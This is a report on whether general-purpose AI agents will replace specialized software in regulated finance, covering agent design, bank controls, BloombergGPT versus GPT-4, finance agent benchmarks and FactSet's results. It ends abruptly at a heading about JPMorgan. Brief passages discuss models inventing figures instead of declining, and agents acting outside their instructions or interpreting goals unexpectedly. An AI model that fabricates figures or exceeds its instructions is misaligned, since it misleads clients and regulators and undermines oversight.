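# Will general-purpose AI agents replace specialized systems in regulated finance?

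## What would count as replacement, and what is being replaced

Banks, brokers and asset managers run on specialized software. One program checks new customers' names against sanctions lists, another estimates whether a borrower will repay, and another records who owns what. Regulators inspect much of this work. Since 2025 these firms have also begun using general-purpose AI agents. The agents can read documents, query databases and carry out tasks with many steps, so they can do parts of the work done by the older programs and their operators. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) cites a June 2026 KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting agents. A pilot can end in several ways, and the agent replaces the older software in only one of them.

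### Agents and the software they meet

A general-purpose agent uses a large language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and its developer did not build it for one financial job. It has four parts. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. The tools are programs the model can call, such as a database query, a calculator or an email account. Permissions determine which tools and records the agent may use, and whether it may change the records or only read them. Instructions state in ordinary language what the agent should achieve and what it should avoid. The model reads the instructions, requests a tool, receives the result and chooses the next step, repeating this loop until it marks the task as complete or a limit stops it.

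If a bank changes any of the parts, it has a different agent, even if the model is the same. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, made this point in its response to a 2026 consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It wanted the guidance to cover the whole assembly, including memory, data and the points where people decide, because two institutions following the same practices could otherwise draw the agent's boundary in different places. Permissions strongly affect an agent's safety exposure, meaning the harm that could follow if it errs, is misused or acts outside its instructions. An agent that can send payments has more exposure than one that can only draft them, even if both run on the same model.

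Many products called agents are meant for narrow tasks. FINRA oversees US brokers, and one of its executives, Greg Ruppert, lists the types of agents those brokers are beginning to explore in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. They include agents for fraud detection, surveillance and trade execution. If such a product runs on a general language model, it is still a general-purpose agent, only with narrow instructions.

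A specialized system, by contrast, is software or a statistical model that does one financial job. Finance relies on four main kinds.

A rule engine applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as holding any payment that exceeds a certain amount and goes to a certain country. The same input always gives the same output, and people can look up the rule. Ruppert describes agents as pursuing goals without such predefined rules.

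A statistical scoring model turns facts about a borrower or a payment into a number, such as the probability of default. Its builders fit it to past cases and can later compare the number with what happened. An agent's output is more often a memo or an action. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, notes that generative systems can have a range of acceptable outputs rather than a single correct one, so testing them takes more human judgment. With an agent, the tester also has to judge whether its steps were appropriate.

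Data and analytics terminals supply prices, company accounts and news, along with the calculations traders run on them. Bloomberg's is the best known. A language model does not contain this morning's bond prices, so it has to get them from a data vendor.

The last kind is the system of record, the database that a firm treats as the authoritative account of trades, balances or customers. If a bank's ledger shows a balance of $2 million, the bank acts on that figure. An agent may read or update the entry, but anything it writes elsewhere doesn't have the same authority.

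### One client's path through a bank

A hypothetical pump maker in Ohio expects a bill in euros. It asks a bank for a currency forward, a contract to buy the euros in three months at a rate agreed today.

The bank first has to establish who the client is. An onboarding system, mostly a rule engine, uses the company's country and legal form to determine which papers the bank needs: the registration, the list of directors, and the names of the larger owners. Staff collect the papers and check them against company registers. A screening engine then compares every name with government sanctions lists. Because a name can be spelled several ways, the engine scores near matches as well as exact ones and raises an alert when a score exceeds a set threshold. An analyst then decides whether, for example, a director named "J. Petrov" is the J. Petrov on the list.

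The bank then needs a credit limit for the client, because it could lose money if the client fails before the three months are up. A statistical rating model estimates the client's probability of default from figures such as debt, earnings and cash. A credit officer uses the estimate to set the limit.

The company can now trade. A dealer reads the market rate from a terminal, pricing software adds the bank's margin, and an order system, another rule engine, checks that the deal fits within the limit. The bank books the trade in its trading system of record, which numbers the trade, schedules the payments and passes entries to the general ledger. Finally, a reconciliation system matches the bank's record against the client's confirmation and, once money moves, against statements from other banks. It lists every mismatch, called a "break", for someone to investigate.

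People do the work that falls between these systems, such as reading incorporation papers, clearing false alerts, copying figures and tracking down discrepancies between records. *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, opens with an employee who reads a customer's balance off a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. An agent that takes over the typing does the employee's work, while both systems remain in use. Much of the work banks now give to agents is of this kind, including the trade accounting and client vetting that Goldman Sachs is automating with the AI company Anthropic. Reports that agents are "replacing" something may therefore mean that agents have taken over a person's task without replacing any software.

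### Four possible outcomes

Introducing agents at any of these steps can leave the older system in one of four conditions. The sanctions check illustrates all four.

| Outcome | What happens to the specialized system | At the sanctions check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The bank switches it off and an agent does its work | The agent compares the names with the lists itself, and no screening engine runs |
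| Layering | It stays, and an agent operates it or handles its output | The engine raises the alert; the agent gathers evidence and drafts a decision |
| Rebuilding | The bank uses an agent to write its own narrow tool, which takes the place of a vendor's | A new in-house engine screens the names, and the vendor's contract ends |
| No change | It stays and works as before | The engine raises the alert and an analyst clears it |

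Layering is appealing where the old system is hard to remove. PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* (2026) reports that banks keep their core systems, the ledgers that hold customer accounts, because replacing them is costly and disruptive. It describes a plan by two suppliers, Sutherland and FlowX.AI, to run agents on top of those cores. Rebuilding still leaves a specialized system doing the daily work, because the agent helps create a new tool and need not be running once the bank has finished it. This is easy to mistake for replacement because a vendor loses a customer and an agent was involved.

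A firm can also deliberately keep its existing system. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the non-AI model already in use. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, and stability was among its weaknesses. Its training data also did not represent the data it would process in production. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Both models were narrow and neither was an agent, but a bank deciding whether to replace its screening engine with an agent faces a similar comparison.

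Each outcome applies to a step in a workflow, so a single bank can show all four at once, and knowing that it uses agents isn't enough to determine which ones occurred. BNY, a large US custody bank, gives what it calls digital employees their own logins and nicknames. Its chief executive, Robin Vince, said in remarks quoted by Almazora that one of them, Payment Pete, can operate in the bank's systems, has tasks every day, and has a human manager who trains it and checks its work. The login suggests layering, since Payment Pete needs a system to log in to. But the agent may also have replaced a narrower program that handled the same payments, or it may have taken over work that clerks did. To classify the case, one would have to know what did the task previously, whether any earlier program still runs, and which result takes effect when that program and the agent disagree.

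Official surveys also don't clearly separate replacing existing systems from complementing them. The FSB's draft describes AI as gradually replacing or complementing insurers' rule-based systems, and it covers all types of AI, not just agents.

### What a regulated firm has to be able to show

A bank cannot adopt or retire a system just because the alternative is cheaper. The decision has to pass through several layers of control, and those controls affect which of the four outcomes the bank can reach.

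Model risk management is a bank's set of practices for testing, approving, monitoring and limiting the models it relies on. It aims to prevent bad decisions caused by a wrong model or by a sound model used for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, applies the word "model" only to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The credit-rating model on the Ohio company's path clearly qualifies, but a plain rule engine does not, and the guidance also excludes agents.

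Validation is an independent check that a model is sound and works for its intended use, and it generally comes before first use. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, then compare its outputs with real outcomes. If the rating model gave a thousand companies a 1% chance of default within a year, about ten should have defaulted. Monitoring continues afterwards because customers and markets change. The Federal Reserve also asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence in the organisation to get a model changed.

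Third-party risk is the risk a firm takes on by depending on an outside supplier. Banks have long faced it with vendor software, because the vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret while the bank remains responsible for checking that the product works. Agents add another supplier, the company that runs the language model, and many banks may depend on the same one.

Having a human in the loop means that a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can execute trades and money transfers once an adviser has approved the transaction. The FSB strengthened its advice on human approval in October 2026. Its final guidance tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek that approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express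 Tribune. The FSB also dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

All these practices stem from the fact that a regulated firm must be able to explain and reproduce its decisions, a requirement that predates AI. A US lender that refuses a consumer a loan must give that person specific reasons. Examiners review decisions years later. A firm that discovers one wrong decision has to find the others that went wrong in the same way, which it can hardly do without knowing how the first one happened.

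Suppose the Ohio company had a sanctioned owner whom the bank missed. With a screening engine, staff can reload that day's list and settings, run the name again and see why no alert appeared. An agent may give a different answer on a second run, because language models usually have an element of chance in their output, suppliers update them, and, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns, small changes in the wording of a request can change the result significantly. So the firm has to reconstruct the decision from records. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, lists what FINRA has in mind for generative AI: logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors and bias. For an agent, the FSB would add the sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions. An examiner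 can learn from such a log what the agent did, but finding out whether it would do the same again takes repeated testing.

How much explanation a firm needs depends on the task. The FSB accepts less explainable AI in some fraud detection, where it predicts better, and expects more explanation where AI weighs heavily in credit or insurance decisions. Under the draft, if extra controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm tolerates, the firm should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. A firm can therefore keep a rule engine even when a more capable system is available.

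### Three answers to the question

One forecast is that agents will absorb specialized tools. A bank buys separate programs for onboarding, credit memos and reconciliation partly because each has its own screens and fixed sequence of steps. An agent that can follow a written procedure would make many of these programs redundant. AI companies are already selling agents for this kind of work. In May 2026 Anthropic released agents for pitchbooks, credit memos, client identity screening and statement audits. Rishi Choudhary, who runs the vendor Kastle, partly agrees with the forecast. In PYMNTS's *Do Banks Need AI Employees More Than They Do Core Upgrades?* (2026), he says banks may gain most by treating agents as employees instead of software. If this forecast is right, banks will let software licences lapse without buying other narrow products to replace them.

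Others expect agents to raise demand for the tools. An agent working out a client's exposure still needs a price feed, a risk calculator and a ledger, and it can query them far more often than a person would. Morgan Stanley is opening its stock-plan administration platforms to agents that its corporate clients build. Mark Mitchell, the unit's product chief, expects those clients eventually to stop logging in and have agents pull the data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside systems. They would still be customers of the platform but would no longer use its screens. Software vendors are also putting agents inside their own products. Graham (2026) writes in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* that such features have become common in capital-markets workflow tools, but questions whether the trend can last.

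The remaining answer is that firms will use coding agents to build their own specialized systems. Banks buy narrow tools because writing and maintaining them in-house has cost more than the licence, and coding agents lower that cost. Ruppert lists software-development agents, which write, test and debug code, among the types that brokers are exploring. If so, the vendor loses the contract, but the bank still uses a specialized system, which it now owns and has to test, document and repair itself.

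## BloombergGPT: a finance-specific language model overtaken by general ones

In March 2023, Bloomberg published *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a language model it had built for finance. The paper cited earlier models for science and medicine as evidence that "general models cannot replace" models built for a specialist field. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the same month. Later that year, researchers compared the two models' scores and found GPT-4 ahead on most of the tasks they had in common.

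The specialized systems described earlier each do one job, but Bloomberg wanted BloombergGPT to judge the tone of news, pick out company names and answer questions about accounts. Bloomberg's engineers specialized the model for the finance industry through the text they trained it on.

### How Bloomberg built it

The model has 50.6 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. Its engineers assembled 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text, such as Wikipedia and computer code. Most of the financial text came from web pages that Bloomberg had selected as relevant to finance. Company filings supplied 14 billion tokens, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis supplied about 5 billion, less than 1% of the whole dataset.

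Bloomberg trained the model on 512 graphics chips for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 chip-hours. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open project, estimates that this computing cost $2.67 million. The total cost was higher because the estimate leaves out staff and Bloomberg's decades of collecting documents.

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, three general models that anyone could download. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tasks and a close second on the fifth. Its lead was much wider on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, where it averaged 62.5 out of 100, against 35.8 for the runner-up. Sentiment here means whether investors would see news as good or bad for a company. For example, a headline about 10,000 job cuts sounds bad but may lift the share price.

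These were fairly weak models to compare against. The comparison did not include ChatGPT or GPT-4. It also left out small models that other researchers had built for individual tasks, because those had been tested under different conditions.

### GPT-4 on the same tasks

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) filled both gaps in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The team, from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan's AI research group, ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight public datasets. They tried prompts with no worked examples and with a few, and for one set of calculations they also had the models write out their reasoning. They compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores and with those of small models trained on labelled examples of one task.

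The score for the question-answering tasks is the percentage of correct answers. For the other tasks it is F1, which equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's labels that are right and recall *R* is the share of the true labels that it finds. A model that labels everything has high recall but poor precision, so it gets a low F1. The table shows the best score for each contender.

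| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named target | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about a stock | – | 72 | 72 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Labelling people, places and organisations | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Labelling how two entities are related | – | 47 | 56 |
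| Single questions on company reports | – | 78 | 69 |
| Linked questions on company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

Some of the comparisons in the table are rough. Li and colleagues could not run BloombergGPT, because Bloomberg never released it. Each team drew its own test samples for the first two sentiment tasks. Their versions of the headline data also had different numbers of categories, so the four-point gap on headlines means little. GPT-4 may also have been trained on some of these public datasets, and OpenAI has not disclosed what text it used.

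The last row is the most reliable, because both teams used the same 421 test conversations. GPT-4 scored 33 points higher than BloombergGPT, although its version of the test was, if anything, harder. Each question builds on earlier ones, and Bloomberg's team supplied the correct earlier answers, while Li and colleagues made GPT-4 rely on its own.

GPT-4 still fell well short of human experts, who got 91% of the single questions right. ChatGPT, the weaker of the two OpenAI models, once added $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million and got $3,672 million, which is $1 billion too high.

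BloombergGPT's lower score weakens the case for building another model like it, but does not show that Bloomberg stopped using it. Li and colleagues also did not test GPT-4 on the internal tasks where BloombergGPT had done best.

### Why general training won, and where small models held out

Training on financial text did help. BloombergGPT beat two larger general models, OPT and BLOOM, on all five public tasks. OPT was only somewhat larger, but BLOOM had more than three times as many parameters, so size alone can't explain GPT-4's win. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gained from both scale and better training, including training on human feedback. That is plausible, but they could not test it without knowing how OpenAI built the model.

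A more concrete reason is that the supply of financial text is limited. Wu and colleagues used published scaling estimates to calculate that the best design for their computing budget was a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Bloomberg had about 0.7 trillion. It could have added more general text, but the team did not want finance to make up less than half of the mix, a constraint that developers of general models don't have.

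The hardest tasks also depended on skills not specific to finance. Working out a growth rate from a company report means finding two numbers in a table and dividing correctly. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, its score on the single questions rose from 69% to 78%. On questions that took more than two calculation steps, even ChatGPT beat the small model trained for the task, by 32% to 23%.

Owners of a finance-specific model also have to keep paying to update it. BloombergGPT's financial training data ends in July 2022, and *FinGPT* points out that retraining such a model as markets change is expensive. A bank that rents a general model gets the next version without training anything.

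Labelling tasks were different because the right answer depends on convention. Wu and colleagues give the made-up headline "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". A labeller has to decide whether to tag "Mr. Musk" or only "Musk", whether Twitter is an organisation or a product, and whether to tag Bloomberg when it is only the outlet reporting the news. Each firm settles these points in its own guidelines, and the scoring accepts only exact matches. A general model that sees 20 examples has to guess most of the rules, whereas a small model can learn them from a large set of labelled documents.

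The best labeller in the table is a conditional random field, a fairly old statistical method that labels each word using the words around it. It scored 83 after training on loan agreements much like the test documents, but only 17 after training on ordinary news, which is worse than GPT-4 with no examples. So a narrow model can lose its advantage when the documents differ from its training data.

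These scores are three years old. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a bank could include its whole labelling manual, which ought to narrow the gap. The small model would probably still be cheaper to run on millions of near-identical documents. None of the eight datasets involved predicting defaults or fraud from tables of numbers, where the specialized alternatives are other kinds of model.

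### Finance agents in late 2026

Sorting headlines is a small part of an analyst's work, and newer tests use longer tasks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, has run several editions of one such test. OpenAI's o3 led the first with 48.3%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) with 64.4%. Vals AI then made the test harder, and the same model scored 51.5% on the new edition.

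Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. In a typical question, the agent must compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's managed their inventory in 2024 and calculate the difference in days. The agent has two hours and can search company filings and the web, read the pages it finds, look up share prices and use a calculator.

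Three language models grade each answer against a set of weighted checks. An answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. If the difference in days were a dealbreaker, an agent that found every filing but got the last subtraction wrong would score zero.

Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on this edition in late October, with 65.4%. The best result was 55.8% under a stricter count that requires an answer to pass every check. A revised edition, v2.1, has since replaced it. In the November standings of Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads v2.1 with 69.5%, while Gemini 4 Neon has 68.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 60.7%.

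On v2, the best agents scored above 80% on analysing earnings and on extracting and calculating reported figures, but the best score was 52% on comparing the valuations of similar companies and 34.5% on financial modelling. Comparing valuations requires adjusting each company's accounts to a common basis.

Modelling scores are much higher on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), where the agent builds a complete spreadsheet model, such as one for a takeover, from files it receives. An expert would need at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 took about half an hour, at a cost of $16, and scored 76.7%. The gap between 34.5% and 76.7% is probably due largely to the rules, since this test provides the data and gives credit for each part that works.

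In the breakdown of that score, 89% of the formulas in workbooks Fable 5.1 built from scratch passed, but only 64% of the numbers did. A formula passes if it points to the right cells. If one of those cells holds a wrong input, the formula's result is wrong, and so are the results of all the formulas that depend on it. A professional-looking workbook can therefore give the wrong price for the company.

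Another test, *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), grades the whole chain of work. Fifty-two finance professionals wrote its 928 questions and split each answer into steps that a grader can check separately. Most of the paper's authors work at Rogo, which sells AI tools to financial firms. In one question, the agent has to decide whether the adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million reported by Dayforce, a software company, is too high if money spent on developing software counts as a real cost. It is too high by $90.1 million, and the agent also earns points for finding the right year and working out what management had left out. The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points on average. Newer models have come out since June, so that figure is probably out of date.

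Specialized models still appear in these rankings, but in a cheaper form than Bloomberg's. Ling 3.0 Flash, a small general model, scored 30.3% on Finance Agent v2. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, a version apparently adapted for finance, scored 54.9% at four cents a question, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at $6.82. But another small general model, MiMo V2.6 Flash, scored 56.3% at seven cents. The finance version also scored only 36.8% on the Excel test, so what it learned did not carry over well to a related task.

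### Wrong answers and blank ones

When an agent doesn't know a figure, Finance Agent v2 gives it zero whether it leaves a blank or invents a number. In a bank, inventing a number is much worse, because a person will handle a blank, but an invented number may go straight into a client's statement or a regulatory return, where it can be a breach even if unintentional.

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this habit. It consists of factual questions from many fields, and the model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In November 2026, the firm's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude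 Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly, so about 28% of its answers are false. With a rate of 4%, the second answers 16 wrongly, so under 3% of its answers are false, and it leaves 384 questions blank. A reviewer would have to check all 836 of the first model's answers to find the false ones, even though that model looks more helpful.

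The finance rankings don't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On Finance Agent v2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 67.7%, but one of them guesses about twelve times as often as the other when it doesn't know. A low guessing rate is also not enough to recommend a model. One tiny model had a rate of 1%, which even a model that knows very little can achieve by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong.

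These rates come from general factual questions, whereas an agent in a bank would normally look up a figure. They matter most when the lookup fails, perhaps because a database is down or a filing omits the number. A bank can reduce the risk of a wrong figure by requiring a source for every figure and having ordinary software check the figure against it. This works for figures copied from a document but less well for estimates.

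### From test questions to a bank's work

Both finance-agent tests use public information, mostly standardized, audited company filings. A bank's internal records are messier. When its ledger and a client's confirmation disagree about a trade, there may be no document that shows which is right, and someone has to phone the client. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out private databases, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would work with a bank's own systems.

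Each question also needs one right answer so that it can be graded. Wang and colleagues had their writers state any assumption that wasn't obvious. In practice, choosing the assumption is often the hard part of the job, and two competent analysts may choose differently. AI systems are still weak at reports that leave room for such judgement. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide from August, cites a test of complete research reports in which professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI systems scored 2.31.

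The tests may make agents look worse than they would in everyday work. The question writers for Wang and colleagues set out to write difficult questions and tried them on leading agents first, so the routine requests that fill much of an analyst's week are underrepresented. A bank can also set up the work to suit the agent. In the Excel test, Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% when it filled in a prepared workbook and 72.6% when it started from nothing, even though every cell in the prepared workbook had to match exactly.

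Liability is harder to build into a test. A wrong answer only lowers the agent's score, and none of these agents can send a payment or file a return. An average score of 70% could be useful for a first draft that an analyst will check, but it would be far too low for a figure that goes out unchecked. Even 99% might not be enough if one of the remaining errors affected the bank's largest client.

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared general models with narrow ones on the same task. The 2026 tests score agents against an answer key and rank them against each other on work that people do, so they leave open whether general models outperform narrow ones. The agents use specialized tools for this work, and most of the leading models on Finance Agent v2 use the calculator more than any other tool.

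## FactSet and the proxy advisers: which outside vendors lose customers

The agents in those tests depended on tools for searching company filings and looking up prices. Banks and fund managers buy many such tools from outside vendors. FactSet, which sells financial data and software for analysing it, grew faster in 2026 than it had the year before. But ISS and Glass Lewis, proxy advisers that tell fund managers how to vote at shareholder meetings, lost the US business of JPMorgan's asset management arm to an in-house AI platform that year.

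### The share price fall of February 2026

On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Shares in data, professional-services and software companies were already falling, and they fell much further the following Tuesday. Some investors blamed the plug-ins, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, fell nearly 18% during the day and closed about 16% lower. London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs the exchange and sells market data, fell 13%.

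Two days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was better at financial research. FactSet's shares dropped 10%, Fortune (2026) reported, and S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq also fell sharply.

Thomson Reuters and FactSet shares recovered some of their losses on February 24, when Anthropic announced ten plug-ins built with data and software companies. Thomson Reuters rose 11.8% that day and FactSet 6.3%, according to Fintool's *Software Stocks Stage Relief Rally as Anthropic Pivots from Disruption to Partnership* (2026). Even Thomson Reuters did not fully recover, since it needed a 19% gain to reverse its earlier one-day fall of 16%.

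A share price can fall this far without any customers leaving. LSEG's did, even though interactive investor's *AI software sell-off* pointed out that the company had no overlap with Anthropic's product. One analyst, quoted on bbc.bm, complained that the market was sentencing the whole sector "before trial". Another told Semafor, in *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026), that security concerns would probably keep large companies from deploying such tools at all. Investors were also worried about software companies' revenue. Bloomberg figures in The Edge Singapore showed that 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts that season, against 85% of technology companies as a whole.

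But good results in the following months don't prove that investors were wrong, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead. A standard formula values a company at *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is the cash it will pay its owners next year, *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the long-run growth rate. With *r* at 9% and *g* at 5%, the company is worth 25 times *D*. If investors lower *g* to 4.5%, the value falls 11%, to about 22 times *D*. So FactSet's 10% drop could mean only that investors expected slightly slower growth for decades, which one year of sales can't confirm or rule out.

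The fear partly faded. FactSet paid an average of $219 a share when it bought back stock between March and May. At the end of September the company was worth $9.25 billion, according to StockStory's *FactSet (NYSE:FDS) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q3 CY2026* (2026), which is roughly $260 a share.

### FactSet's year

FactSet's fiscal year runs to the end of August, so the share price fall came in the middle of fiscal 2026. The company prefers to measure its business by annual subscription value, the revenue it expects over the next twelve months from existing subscriptions. "Organic" growth in this figure excludes acquisitions, disposals and currency movements.

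| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Forecast for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic growth in subscription value | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.0% to 6.5% |
| Revenue | $2.32 billion | $2.48 billion | $2.60 to $2.63 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 36.3% | 34.5% | at least 34.75% |
| Net profit | about $597 million | about $533 million | – |

In September 2025, FactSet (2025) forecast growth of 4% to 6% for the year. In March 2026, in its first results after the share price fall, FactSet (2026) raised the forecast to between 5.4% and 6.7%. Its year-end release reported final growth of 7.0%, above both ranges. Few clients were leaving. At the end of May, FactSet reported annual retention of more than 95% of its subscription value.

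Net profit did worse, falling by about a tenth. Holloway (2026), in *FactSet Q4 earnings beat masks GAAP profit slide*, attributes the drop to restructuring costs. Restructuring and severance cost $19.6 million in the third quarter alone. The company prefers to quote adjusted earnings per share, which exclude such items and rose 6% over the year. Much of that rise came from share buybacks. In the third quarter, adjusted earnings were flat, but adjusted earnings per share rose 6.1% because FactSet had 6% fewer shares.

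The adjusted margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, also fell. *FactSet Research Systems Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (Hupp, 2026) reports that Josh Warren, the chief financial officer, blamed spending on infrastructure, cybersecurity and resilience, and bonuses that FactSet pays as soon as it makes a sale. FN2's *FactSet Research Systems Inc. earnings overview*, an automated summary, adds the cost of tokens, which is what FactSet pays to run language models.

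At an investor day in November, FactSet set a target of at least 36% for its adjusted margin by fiscal 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *FactSet (NYSE: FDS) targets an adjusted margin of at least 36% in new outlook*). A 36% margin would still be slightly below that of fiscal 2025. FactSet has not lost its customers to agents so far, but serving them has become more expensive.

The retention rate may also overstate clients' loyalty. If every client had a three-year contract, only a third of the subscription value would come up for renewal each year, so losing 5% of the total would mean losing 15% of the value up for renewal. FactSet's contracts are also getting longer. In the last quarter of the year, most of the subscription value that clients renewed went into company-wide agreements or contracts of three years or more. Many of those clients could not easily leave before 2029, even if agents made the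 product redundant in 2027.

Still, the banks signed voluntarily, and their renewals became about 30% longer. A bank that expected to replace FactSet within a year or two would have wanted a short contract. FactSet says it "broadly" kept its prices in these deals, so it may have given some discounts in return for the longer commitment.

Some of the growth may have come from higher prices instead of new business. If FactSet raised its prices by about as much as the year before, that would explain part of the 7.0% growth but not the rise from 5.7%. A busy takeover market may explain some of that rise, since subscription value grew 9% among dealmakers and only 5% among institutional investors.

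AI products made a modest direct contribution. Warren said they accounted for more than 10% of the subscription value FactSet added in the last quarter. If that refers to the net increase of $86 million, they brought in about $9 million of FactSet's $2.56 billion in annual subscriptions.

### How a data owner can earn from agents

The stronger argument for FactSet is that agents need its data. Suppose an analyst asks an agent how a pump maker's debt compares with that of its competitors. The agent could piece together an answer from the web, or it could use a connector, which is software that lets an AI model query a licensed database. FactSet has built one on the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Morgan Stanley is also using, and launched it with nine datasets, including company accounts, analysts' forecasts, ownership, prices and supply chains.

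The agent sends a request through a connector, naming a company and an item such as total debt. The vendor's server checks that the client's licence covers the dataset and returns the number. The agent then requests the same item for each competitor and compares the figures. This is layering, because the agent still relies on FactSet's database, though the client's analysts may no longer need FactSet's screens.

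The law discourages clients from bypassing the connector. Data licences generally forbid a client to copy the database and build a substitute from it, and many websites' terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of their pages. A bank is less likely than an individual to get away with scraping, because its lawyers, auditors and examiners may ask where a number came from. But these bans protect only the vendor's own copy, so anyone can take the same fact from a public filing if it appears there.

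Record-keeping is another reason for a regulated firm to pay a data vendor. FINRA expects brokers to keep logs of what their AI systems received and produced. With a connector, the firm and the vendor can both record which figure the agent requested, when, and from which dataset. If the agent took the figure from a web page, the page may have changed by the time an examiner asks about it.

FactSet has traditionally sold a separate subscription for each user, and it has about 247,000 users. Suppose a bank pays $20,000 a year for each of 100 analysts, or $2 million. If agents let it manage with 70 analysts, the vendor loses $600,000 a year, even though the bank may be using more data. A company-wide agreement with a fee that doesn't depend on the number of users avoids this loss until the next renewal. Charging for each request would avoid it altogether, and the vendor would earn more as agents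 did more of the work.

FactSet is moving its clients from per-seat licenses to company-wide agreements. By the end of August, more than 650 clients had a contract or a trial for the connector. Requests from client software rose sevenfold in one quarter, while organic subscription value rose about 3.5%. Some of those requests came from trials, and under a flat fee extra requests add no revenue until the client renews. FactSet has shown that demand from agents is growing quickly, but it has not yet shown that it can charge for much of that demand. FN2 lists usage-based pricing among the things FactSet still has to manage.

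FactSet's chief executive, Sanoke Viswanathan, said that clients using its AI products increased their spending twice as fast as other clients in the last quarter. Most of the clients who added the connector to an existing desktop subscription also spent more overall. This is only weak evidence that agents raise demand for specialized tools, because an expanding bank is more likely both to try new products and to buy more of the old ones.

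Connectors could also hurt individual vendors. Analysts who have spent ten years learning one terminal's commands are reluctant to change, which has protected the terminal's vendor. Agents don't depend on that kind of experience, so if two vendors offer the same price data through the same standard, a bank can move its agents to the cheaper one with far less disruption. Agents may therefore increase total spending on data while making any one supplier easier to replace.

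LSEG and Thomson Reuters are useful comparisons, though the evidence on both comes mostly from the stock market. LSEG's shares fell 13% even though it owns data that agents need. That drop is better evidence of how broadly investors were selling than of what LSEG's clients were doing.

Thomson Reuters is a more mixed case. Court judgments are public, so an agent can read them too, and its Westlaw service mainly adds editors' summaries and classifications. Investors may have had this in mind when they sold Thomson Reuters shares more heavily than those of the other data firms, although Anthropic had also just released a tool for legal work, which is Westlaw's market. The shares then had their best day in weeks when Anthropic announced plug-ins that work with vendors' products, so investors evidently cared whether agents would use those products or bypass them.

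### JPMorgan drops the proxy advisers

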